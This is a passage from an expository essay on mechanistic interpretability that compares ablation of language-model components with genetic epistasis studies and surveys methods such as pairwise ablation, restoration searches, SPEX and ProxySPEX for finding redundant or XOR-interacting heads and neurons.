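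The lack of evidence for XOR pairs may partly reflect a lack of searching. Chen and colleagues' sorting scheme has no XOR gate, so it could not have identified one. Sign reversals also occur in other fields. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. There could be unrecognised XOR pairs among the components that researchers already list as important or harmful. If so, single ablation has identified the components but not the relation between them.

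Two narrower arguments still hold. Averages over random masks miss balanced XOR pairs, if networks contain any. Single ablation misses redundant pairs, which networks do contain. The genetic parallel for missing redundant pairs is synthetic lethality in knockout experiments, not pure epistasis in a population.

### Choosing the unit

A gene is a unit that the cell itself copies and uses, whether or not anyone studies it, whereas a network researcher has to choose whether to ablate heads, neurons, whole layers or learned features. This choice affects which dependences single ablation can detect.

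Suppose a and b are the activities of two neurons, and both equal 1 on some prompt. A researcher could describe the same state by the sum s = a + b and the difference d = a − b. Many learned features are similar combinations of many more neurons. The table shows the drop in output from setting each quantity to zero, calculated with the formulas from the discussion of gradients.

| Pattern | Ablate a or b | Ablate s | Ablate d |
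|---|---|---|---|
| **AND** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **OR** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **XOR** | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Addition** | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

On this prompt d is already zero, so ablating s removes both neurons at once. This has a large effect for the redundant pair, where ablating either neuron alone has none, but no effect for the XOR pair, where ablating either neuron alone does. Merging two components into one unit therefore allows single-unit ablation to detect redundancy but causes it to miss XOR. Since redundancy is the better-documented problem, merging would usually be worthwhile.

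It is hard to know which components to merge without having already found the redundancy. Treating each layer's heads as a unit, the obvious choice, only partly works in GPT-2 small because the three name movers and their eight backups are spread across three layers, with four heads in layer 9, five in layer 10 and two in layer 11. Ablating layer 9 removes two name movers and two backups together, which is better than ablating a single head but leaves seven of the eleven running. Ablating layer 10 also removes head 10.7, which counteracts the others.

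Li and Subramani show that the choice of unit can greatly change what an analysis of a model finds. They analysed the same tasks with attention heads and MLP blocks as units and then with single neurons. At their main settings, a median of 88.6% of the heads and blocks in a single prompt's circuit belonged to the set that recurred across the task, compared with 3.9% of the neurons. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task more than ablating another task's circuit did, by 0.7 percentage points for heads and blocks and 29.4 points for neurons.

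Coarse units recurred from prompt to prompt but weren't specific to a task, whereas fine units were task-specific but didn't recur. The indirect object identification (IOI) task was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This is less surprising because the task depends heavily on attention heads, which a list of MLP neurons leaves out.

Geneticists also choose which units to test. The markers in an association scan may stand in for unmeasured variants. A better map of the genome can correct a poorly chosen marker, but it is less clear that a network has a correct set of units to discover.

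### Are neurons the natural units?

That question became a public dispute in late 2026. For several years, many researchers had preferred learned features to neurons because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. They usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts across the same neurons.

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons had largely been misread and are a network's legible building blocks. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many jobs that seemed unrelated had grown out of one another.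 For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

If Cammarata is right, networks have units that analysts don't have to invent, and the comparison with genes becomes more natural. Several results support this claim. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both a prompt about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to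 the output, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John.

The example also shows that the argument is hard to settle because the answer depends on how researchers define a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several tests they use, such as whether a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs or plays a single causal role, and argues that the same unit can pass one test and fail another. Cammarata also concedes that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

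Others reject the conclusion. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat each neuron as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center reportedly said that people understand less than 0.01% of the most advanced models.

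The dispute over whether each neuron has one job matters less for the blind spot than it might seem, because several neurons could share the same job even if each had only one. Two neurons could both do nothing but add "John", and a researcher who ablated either alone might see no change. Shone and Dunlap's results point in this direction. The neurons behind a fact generally represented related concepts, but it usually took many of them to make the model fail. Legible neurons would not make redundancy rarer, but they would make it easier to find, because a researcher could look for neurons with matching descriptions.

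Tigges and colleagues removed 92.2% of activations and kept the strongest, but this doesn't show that the model can do without the neurons that produced the removed activations. A backup neuron activates only weakly until the neuron it replaces is removed, so this test would count it as dispensable.

The problem may be worse in larger models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous writer inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold, so there were about 400 times as many pairs among them. Cammarata reports a related change in image models, where a small network has one neuron for cars and a larger one has many neurons for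 particular kinds of car. Ablating one of those would presumably damage overall car recognition less than ablating the single car neuron.

### Values that no input produces

The alleles in an association scan occur in living people, but a component set to zero may be in a state that the network never reaches by itself. Mean ablation has the same problem because, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, the average over many prompts is an activation that no single prompt produces. Even resampled ablation, which uses a real activation, puts it beside activations from a different prompt.

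Ablating combinations of neurons instead of single neurons can add to the problem. In the two-neuron example, suppose that a is 1 and b is 0 on another prompt. Setting their sum to zero while keeping their difference at 1 gives a = 1/2 and b = −1/2. If neither neuron's activation can go below zero, the model never reaches this state without the intervention.

The size of the change also affects how much two components appear to interact. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' proof, the three factors that determine an interaction multiply together:

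interaction = (change in the component) × (curvature) × (change in the rest),

where curvature measures how far the later computation departs from a straight line, averaged over the states involved. The same algebra applies to two heads that write to the residual stream without feeding each other. If both ablations moved the heads only half as far and the curvature stayed the same, the interaction term would be a quarter as large. In experiments on six IOI heads, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the patch moved the head.

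In single ablation, artificial replacement values mostly make irrelevant components look important by disrupting the model. They don't make redundancy harder to detect, and a value far from the component's normal one can even help reveal it. They pose a greater risk in joint ablation, where part of an apparent interaction may come from pushing the model into an unusual state.

Biologists answer the same objection by pointing out that a yeast strain with two deleted genes shows what the cell can do without them, even if the strain has never existed outside a laboratory. The objection therefore weakens the comparison between ablation and a population scan much more than the comparison between ablation and a knockout. Researchers can also check whether a result depends on the replacement value. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with means instead of zeros, and their conclusions held.

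### Rerunning the same model

A researcher can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a component, changing nothing else. The effect therefore can't be missed because it is too small for the data, which is one of the two reasons a part can show no effect. A geneticist may need hundreds of thousands of people to detect M170 when its frequencies are close to balance. For two network components, four runs on a prompt give all four entries of the table exactly.

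Repeating the same ablation does not help detect a component whose removal alone has exactly zero effect, such as one of two perfectly redundant heads.

Network experiments also have sampling error. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat their explanations as statistical estimates, which vary with the inputs they choose. The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues warn that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. The number of tests is a problem here, as it is in genetics. If a researcher tested 350,208 irrelevant neurons at a significance level of 0.05, about 17,500 would appear significant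 by chance.

In a network, the variation comes from prompts rather than people. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating every head did less damage than ablating the IOI circuit alone in 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs. A researcher who looked at only one pair would have had about a one in seven chance of missing this effect.

### Recombination, families and genotype frequencies

Three features of genetics have no direct counterpart in a network. One is recombination, the exchange of DNA between a person's two copies of a chromosome when eggs or sperm form. It gradually breaks up combinations of alleles, so distant loci vary independently and geneticists can separate their effects. Nearby markers stay correlated, so two of them can appear to interact when they don't.

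A network researcher can use random masks to switch components off independently of one another, and knows which ones are off. This is a clear advantage over a population scan, in which neighbouring markers are hard to tell apart because they are often inherited together. The advantage disappears if the researcher only observes the network, because neurons that fire together are just as hard to tell apart from their activity alone.

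Trained networks also have no siblings to compare. Geneticists can use sick siblings to find the loci in M170, a case of pure epistasis, even if nobody measures the partner locus. Two models trained from different random starting points can't substitute for siblings, because head 9.9 in one has no particular relation to head 9.9 in the other. A researcher who relies on averages over random masks therefore has no equivalent method for finding components that matter only in combination.

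It is possible to build an artificial version, however. Take an XOR pair and a mask that keeps each component with probability one half. Make a "sibling" mask by copying each component's state from the first mask with probability one half and drawing it afresh otherwise. Then collect the pairs of runs in which the output is 1 both times:

- If the siblings' state for A was a fresh draw, the two outputs are independent, and both are 1 with probability 1/4.
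- If it was a copy, the outputs agree whenever the states of B agree, which has a probability of 3/4. Both outputs are then 1 with probability 3/8.

Among the selected pairs, the states of A and B are therefore each copies 60% of the time instead of 50%, although each component's average effect is zero. Both are copies in 40% of the selected pairs, compared with the 36% expected if the two were independent. Li and Reich describe such a positive correlation between two loci as a sign that they interact. The family design can therefore be used on network components, but a researcher who can control the masks has little need of it, because ablating A with B held fixed reveals the effect directly.

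Finally, networks lack Hardy-Weinberg frequencies, which tie the share of each genotype to the frequency of the alleles. A geneticist has to accept the frequencies in the population, but a network researcher sets the keep rate and can move an XOR pair away from its balance point by changing the rate from 0.5 to 0.9.

Researchers can choose the keep rate in a network, but this helps them detect XOR pairs only if they avoid a rate of one half, which hides every XOR pair in every model. In genetics, the balance that hides an XOR pair happens to arise from a population's allele frequencies, and another population may not have it.

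## Searching for jointly necessary components

Ablating every pair of components would reveal the redundant pairs that single ablation misses. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, few enough for a researcher to test, and 487,344 triples. The model's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 679 million pairs and 8 trillion triples. At a thousand tests a second, testing all the neuron pairs would take about eight days, and testing all the triples would take more than 250 years.

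A geneticist with 500,000 markers has 1.25 × 10¹¹ pairs to test and must correct for the number of tests. Dividing the usual 0.05 by the number of pairs gives a threshold of 4 × 10⁻¹³, compared with 10⁻⁷ for testing the markers singly. For the same kind of test and the same effect size, an 80% chance of passing the stricter threshold requires only about 1.7 times as many people as an 80% chance of passing the single-marker threshold.

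### Testing all pairs or filtering first

Before the first large association scans, many geneticists assumed that the correction for multiple testing would make testing all pairs a waste of time. Marchini, Donnelly and Cardon (2005), in *Genome-wide strategies for detecting multiple loci that influence complex diseases*, simulated scans of 300,000 markers in 2,000 patients and 2,000 healthy people. They compared three strategies: testing each locus alone, testing all pairs, and a two-stage search that tested pairs only among markers with a p-value below 0.1 on their own.

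Searching all pairs of loci was often more powerful than searching single loci, even though it involved about 100,000 times as many tests. It was also practical, taking about 33 hours on a ten-node cluster for 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people. All the simulated loci had some individual effect. Marchini and colleagues considered the two-stage search a useful compromise, but noted that only the search of all pairs could find loci with no individual effect.

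Evans, Marchini and colleagues (2006) were less favourable to the compromise in *Two-Stage Two-Locus Models in Genome-Wide Association*. They simulated many more two-locus patterns, this time for continuous traits. If two interacting loci explained 5% of the variation, a search of all pairs could find them with about 80% power in 1,500 people. When the loci interacted, two-stage searches were generally less powerful. For M170, the exclusive-or pattern, power fell at most allele frequencies even if only one of the two markers had to pass the first stage with a p-value below 0.5.

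A locus with no effect of its own has the same distribution of p-values as an irrelevant marker, so it has a 10% chance of passing a first-stage threshold of 0.1. A purely epistatic pair therefore survives 1% of the time if both loci must pass, and 19% of the time if only one must. The same shares of all pairs survive, so the filter is no better than discarding 99% or 81% of pairs at random. Discarding 99% of pairs relaxes the final threshold only from 4 × 10⁻¹³ to 4 × 10⁻¹¹, a small benefit compared with the 99% chance of losing the right pair.

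Real studies have often filtered much more strictly. In *Application of seventeen two-locus models in genome-wide association studies*, Niu, Zhang and Sha (2009) reduced 531,689 markers to the 500 with the lowest p-values and tested every pair of those for an association with rheumatoid arthritis. They found one pair, with a corrected p-value of 0.045, which fitted a recessive-by-recessive model. This is the same form as M1, in which each locus also has an effect of its own. A purely epistatic pair would have had about one chance in a million of being tested.

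Filtering by single ablation could rank a redundant pair of components last, below even irrelevant components. Ablating an irrelevant component usually changes the output slightly, while ablating one of two components that back each other up perfectly may not change it at all.

A significant pair of loci may also be the wrong pair. Verhoeven, Casella and McIntyre (2010), in *Epistasis: Obstacle or Advantage for Mapping Complex Traits?*, found that interaction often made loci easier to detect. But if one allele at each locus was rare, their search almost never identified both correct loci, even with 1,000 people.

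A search can also build larger sets from results for pairs. Wongseree, Assawamakin and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting purely epistatic multi-locus interactions by an omnibus permutation test*, started with the most significant pair of markers and kept adding pairs as long as the combined evidence improved. To test this evidence, they shuffled the labels "patient" and "healthy" 10,000 times and recalculated the result each time. The method selected 11 markers in four genes from 7,065 markers that showed no effect of their own on type 2 diabetes. It found no interaction between the genes, so the significant pairs presumably lay within single genes. These pairs are weak evidence of epistasis, because nearby markers can appear to interact when they don't.

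### Testing whether a part interacts with anything

Another approach is to test whether a locus interacts with any other locus, without identifying its partner. MAPIT, which Lorin Crawford and colleagues introduced in 2017, tests whether each locus's interactions with all other loci together explain any variation in a trait. A geneticist with 500,000 markers then needs 500,000 tests, and can limit the search for partners to the loci that pass. Unlike a filter on single-locus effects, MAPIT can retain loci that affect the trait only through interactions.

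In 2025, Julian Stamp, Crawford and colleagues published a successor, the sparse marginal epistasis test, which includes only partners in parts of the genome that other evidence links to the trait. This reduces computation and noise from irrelevant partners, but it misses partners elsewhere.

MAPIT represents an interaction by multiplying the allele counts at the two loci, which limits the interactions it can detect. If all alleles are equally common, it could detect the modified M84, in which half of the interaction variance is additive-by-additive, but it would miss M170, in which all of the interaction variance is dominance-by-dominance.

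A network researcher can ask the same question more directly, by measuring a component's effect against many random backgrounds and checking whether that effect varies. For two components and a keep rate of r, the variance of the effect is:

| Pattern | Variance of A's effect | At a keep rate of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| **AND** | r(1 − r) | 1/4 |
| **OR** | r(1 − r) | 1/4 |
| **XOR** | 4r(1 − r) | 1 |
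| **Addition** | 0 | 0 |

The variance is largest for XOR at a keep rate of one half, where the average effect is zero. Testing for this variance has a drawback, because most components interact with something. If a behaviour needs all of 20 components, the effect of each depends on whether the other 19 work, so all 20 would test positive. The test is more informative if the researcher varies only a group of candidates and leaves the rest of the model intact.

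### Starting from a known part

A geneticist who already knows one disease locus can use it to find a second that interacts with it. Corso and Greenberg (2014), in *Using Linkage Analysis to Detect Gene-Gene Interaction by Stratifying Family Data*, ran a linkage analysis on whole families, removed the children who lacked the known disease allele, and ran it again. If the disease requires risk genotypes at both loci, the removed children could not have developed it, whatever they carried at the second locus. Including them makes the second locus look less closely connected to the disease than it is.

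In simulations of a disease that was recessive at both loci, this step removed about half of the families. Even so, the average LOD score at the second locus rose from 3.0 to 4.6, and the share of datasets with a score of at least 3 rose from 50% to 86%. Corso and Greenberg detected the interaction 60–90% of the time across the models they tried.

Hodge and colleagues' measure, the rise in the LOD score, was unreliable for a disease that requires any two risk alleles across the two loci, so they rescaled it and discarded datasets with little evidence of linkage after the removal. With 100 families, the new version missed at most 2.5% of interactions in which both loci were necessary, and 4.6% of those in the any-two-alleles model. When two genes caused the disease independently, it falsely detected an interaction in at most 1% of datasets. It worked less well for the any-two-alleles model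 when the allele frequencies at the two loci were very different.

Ablating a known circuit before testing other components follows the same logic. In the recessive disease, people with the risk genotype at the known locus have lost one of two safeguards, so the second locus alone determines whether they fall ill. Conditional co-ablation creates the same situation in a model by removing the name movers first. Gong and colleagues need two measurements for each candidate head, plus two shared by all candidates, for a total of 284 across the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small. Pairing each candidate with each of the three name movers would take 423 joint ablations and would miss effects that appear only when all three are removed. Neither the genetic nor the network method helps if both members of a pair are unknown.

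### Restoring components one at a time

A researcher who controls the ablations can search for a jointly necessary set without knowing its size or any of its members:

1. Ablate all n candidates and check that the behaviour is absent.
2. Restore one candidate. If the behaviour is still absent, leave the candidate working. If the behaviour returns, ablate the candidate again.
3. Do the same for every other candidate, once each.

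Suppose a behaviour needs C and also needs either A or B, while D is irrelevant. Restoring the candidates in the order C, D, A, B gives:

| Step | Still ablated | Behaviour | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C, D | absent | |
| Restore C | A, B, D | absent | leave C working |
| Restore D | A, B | absent | leave D working |
| Restore A | B | present | ablate A again |
| Restore B | A | present | ablate B again |

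The procedure ends with the redundant pair, A and B, ablated. After the initial check, it takes one test per candidate, however large the redundant set is.

The procedure is certain to find a jointly necessary set if effects are monotone, meaning that ablating more components never brings the behaviour back. The behaviour is absent at the end because the procedure never accepts a step that restores it. When the researcher tried restoring any component in the final set, the behaviour returned, even though all the other components in that set were ablated at the time. Restoring that component at the end would therefore also bring the behaviour back, so ablating only part of the set is not enough to abolish the behaviour.

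The result depends on the order of restoration. Restoring A, B, C and D in that order leaves only C ablated, which the researcher would have found by single ablation anyway. To look for redundancy, the researcher should first identify the individually necessary components by single ablation and exclude them from the candidates. To look for a second redundant set, the researcher can rerun the procedure while keeping one member of the first set working throughout.

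Small sets take far fewer tests to find. The researcher lists the candidates in some order and uses a binary search to find the shortest initial stretch of the list whose ablation abolishes the behaviour. The last component in that stretch belongs to a jointly necessary set. The researcher keeps it ablated and searches the earlier part of the list for the next member, stopping when ablating the members found so far abolishes the behaviour. Among 36,864 neurons, each search takes about 16 tests, so finding a set of three takes around 50.

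### When ablating more restores the behaviour

Both versions can fail if effects are not monotone. In a three-way XOR, for example, the behaviour is present when an odd number of the three components work. Ablating all three removes the behaviour, and restoring any one brings it back, so the restoring procedure returns all three. But ablating any one of them in the intact model would also have removed the behaviour.

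Language models also break the assumption. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit does more damage than ablating all 144 heads. If the threshold for "absent" lies between the two results, the behaviour counts as absent when the 26 heads are ablated but present when all 144 are, so the procedure cannot start. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes a related oddity in the completeness test for circuits, where removing components can turn an incomplete circuit into a complete one.

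In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) study a common greedy search that works in the opposite direction from the restoring procedure. It starts with the whole model and removes components as long as the remaining circuit still matches the model. They prove that if adding components to a matching circuit never stops it from matching, the search finds a circuit from which no component or group of components can be removed. Their counterexample, where this condition fails, is a network that calculates x₂ by combining several components with XOR, including one that outputs x₂ and two that both output x₁. The circuit made of these three gives the right answer because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but removing both x₁ components together does not.

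Hadad and colleagues can guarantee monotone behaviour with a stricter test. A circuit passes only if it matches the model for every input in a continuous range and every replacement value in a range at least as wide, including any mixture of such values. They check this with a program that proves statements about neural networks. Such proofs are slow. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, finding a circuit proven robust to input changes alone took about ten minutes, compared with a third of a second by testing sampled inputs. Their experiments covered only small image models.

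### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Even if effects are monotone, the restoring procedure may not find the smallest set. It might return five jointly necessary components even though a redundant pair exists elsewhere in the model.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that it is NP-complete to decide whether ablating at most a given number of components can change a network's output on one input. For NP-complete problems, the worst-case running time of every known exact algorithm grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The problem remains hard in shallow networks, and finding a set of components close to the smallest size is also hard in general.

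These are worst-case results for multilayer perceptrons. A trained network might have structure that makes the search easier, though Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Because the problem is NP-complete, researchers can translate it into a standard form and use existing solvers that often work well.

Checking a short list of candidates is much easier. Adolfi and colleagues show that the time needed to test whether a model can withstand the loss of any combination of components from a list grows steeply with the length of the list but not with the size of the model. Ten suspected backups have 1,024 combinations of working and ablated states, regardless of the model's size.

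Jointly necessary sets and circuits also determine each other when effects are monotone. In the example with A, B, C and D, the jointly necessary sets are {C} and {A, B}, and the smallest working circuits are {A, C} and {B, C}. Each circuit contains at least one member of every jointly necessary set, because the behaviour is absent when a whole set is missing. Hadad and colleagues use this relation to find the smallest circuit. They test all sets of up to three components, record those whose removal breaks the behaviour, and look for the smallest group that includes a member of each recorded set. Researchers could use the same enumeration to find redundancy, but it takes so much computation that it is practical only for small networks or short lists of components.

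### Why chosen masks help with XOR

Suppose a model's output is the XOR of an unknown set of its 144 components. If random masks keep each component with probability one half, no smaller part of the set correlates with the output. A search by correlation then has 10,296 possible sets to check if the set has two members, and about 481 million if it has five. Algebra can solve the problem quickly if the outputs are exact, but computer scientists know of no comparably fast method for noisy outputs.

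The members of an XOR are easy to find if the researcher can choose the masks. The researcher picks any background and changes the state of one component at a time. The output changes exactly when that component belongs to the XOR, so 145 runs identify every member, whether there are two or fifty. If the outputs are noisy, the researcher can average repeated runs. Single ablation is this procedure with the intact model as the background.

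This simple method shows which components matter but not which ones belong together. If a model contains several interactions, a researcher also has to separate them. Fourier methods do so by writing the output as a sum of contributions, one for each set of components. A set's coefficient is half the difference between the average output when an even number of its members are ablated and the average when an odd number are. For the four patterns, the coefficients are:

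| Pattern | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AND** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **OR** | 1/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| **XOR** | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| **Addition** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

A component's own coefficient is half its average effect at a keep rate of one half, and a pair's coefficient is minus a quarter of the interaction term. XOR is the simplest pattern here besides addition, because it has only one coefficient apart from the overall average.

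### SPEX

With 144 components there are 2¹⁴⁴ coefficients, but a researcher doesn't need to calculate them all if only a few are large. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) designed masks that recover the large ones.

One way to picture the method is with eight switches. Each component is wired to a random selection of them and is ablated when an odd number of its switches are on. The switches have 256 possible settings, and a Fourier transform of the outputs at those settings gives 256 sums, each over the coefficients of many sets of components. If large coefficients are rare, most sums contain at most one large coefficient.

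To find out which set a large coefficient belongs to, the researcher repeats the 256 runs with certain components flipped from working to ablated or vice versa. The coefficient changes sign if an odd number of the set's members are flipped. Flipping only head 9.9, for example, would show whether the set includes it. Testing each of 144 heads separately would take 144 repeats, but SPEX uses a pattern of flips from error-correcting codes, which computers use to repair garbled messages. With this pattern, about 36 repeats are enough for sets of up to five heads. Kang and colleagues used three different wirings, which brings the total to about 28,000 masks.

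SPEX needs far fewer runs than the 481 million required to test every set of five heads, but more than the 10,441 required to test the intact model, every head and every pair. It is therefore worthwhile for sets larger than pairs or for more components.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on the words and sentences of a prompt, not on model components. SPEX detected that "never" and "fails" combine into praise in "Her acting never fails to impress", whereas methods that score single words credited each separately. It also predicted the outputs for masked prompts up to about 20% better than those methods. On a question-answering task, the interactions it found agreed with the sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that this check cannot confirm the interactions themselves, because the human annotations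 are plain lists that don't record how the items combine.

### Fewer runs, at the cost of XOR

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. The method runs the model on random masks, trains a large collection of small decision trees to predict its outputs, and calculates the Fourier coefficients from the trees. This works because interactions in language models are often hierarchical, meaning that when a set has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. In two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets formed by removing one member from an important set were also important.

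AND and OR are hierarchical, but XOR is not, because only the pair has a coefficient. A decision tree grows by splitting the data on whichever component best predicts the output by itself. At a keep rate of one half, neither member of an XOR pair predicts the output alone, so the splitting rule favors neither. Two-stage genetic scans have the same weakness. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on non-hierarchical interactions.

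They also applied the method to attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they ablated random subsets of the heads in three layers at a time and measured accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. The model kept more of its accuracy when they took interactions into account in choosing which heads to remove. In deeper layers, interactions accounted for more of the variation in accuracy, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Some of these interactions may come only from the threshold between right and wrong answers.

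ProxySHAP, a 2026 successor to ProxySPEX, calculates interaction scores directly from the trees. ProxySPEX first discards the smallest Fourier coefficients, keeping enough to account for 95% of the sum of all the squared coefficients. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) finds that ProxySPEX approaches ProxySHAP's results as it keeps more coefficients, but requires much more computation. Reading the trees more accurately will not reveal an XOR pair they never learned.

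Fourier methods also require that only a few coefficients are large, which is less likely for components than for words. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) lists conditions that guarantee this for inputs, including that the model doesn't rely on interactions among very many inputs and that its average response doesn't fall too sharply as more of the input is hidden. But a model with half its components ablated often fails completely. If a behaviour needs 20 indispensable components, their AND pattern has about a million coefficients, each about one millionth in size, and no sparse method could recover them. Varying only a limited group of candidates, as Butler and colleagues did with three layers at a time, reduces this problem.

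### Choosing a method

The table compares the options for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Each count is the number of different ablations, and the researcher would run each ablation on many prompts.

| Method | Best suited to | Likely to miss | Ablations | Main source of false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | AND, XOR | OR | 145 | artificial replacement values |
| All pairs | any two-component pattern | OR sets of three or more | 10,441 | number of tests |
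| Conditional co-ablation | backups of a known circuit | pairs with no known member | 284 | erasers, which suppress an answer less once its source is gone |
| Restoring one at a time | one OR set of any size | sets with non-monotone effects | 145 | general damage from large ablations |
| SPEX | small sets of any pattern, including XOR | behaviours with many indispensable parts | about 28,000 | several coefficients falling into one sum |
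| ProxySPEX | AND, OR | XOR | about 2,000–8,000 | trees that fit the model poorly |

Testing all pairs of heads is feasible and requires the fewest assumptions. But at a significance level of 0.05, about 500 of the 10,296 pairs would appear to interact by chance, so the researcher needs a corrected threshold of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ or a second set of prompts. For neurons, the restoring procedure with binary search requires the least computation to search for redundancy, if single ablation has already identified the individually necessary neurons.

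Confirming a small candidate set takes little compute, whatever search method found it. A set of five has 32 combinations of working and ablated components, and running them all on new prompts shows whether the set is jointly necessary. The researcher can also compare the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size, and repeat the runs with a second replacement value for the ablated components.
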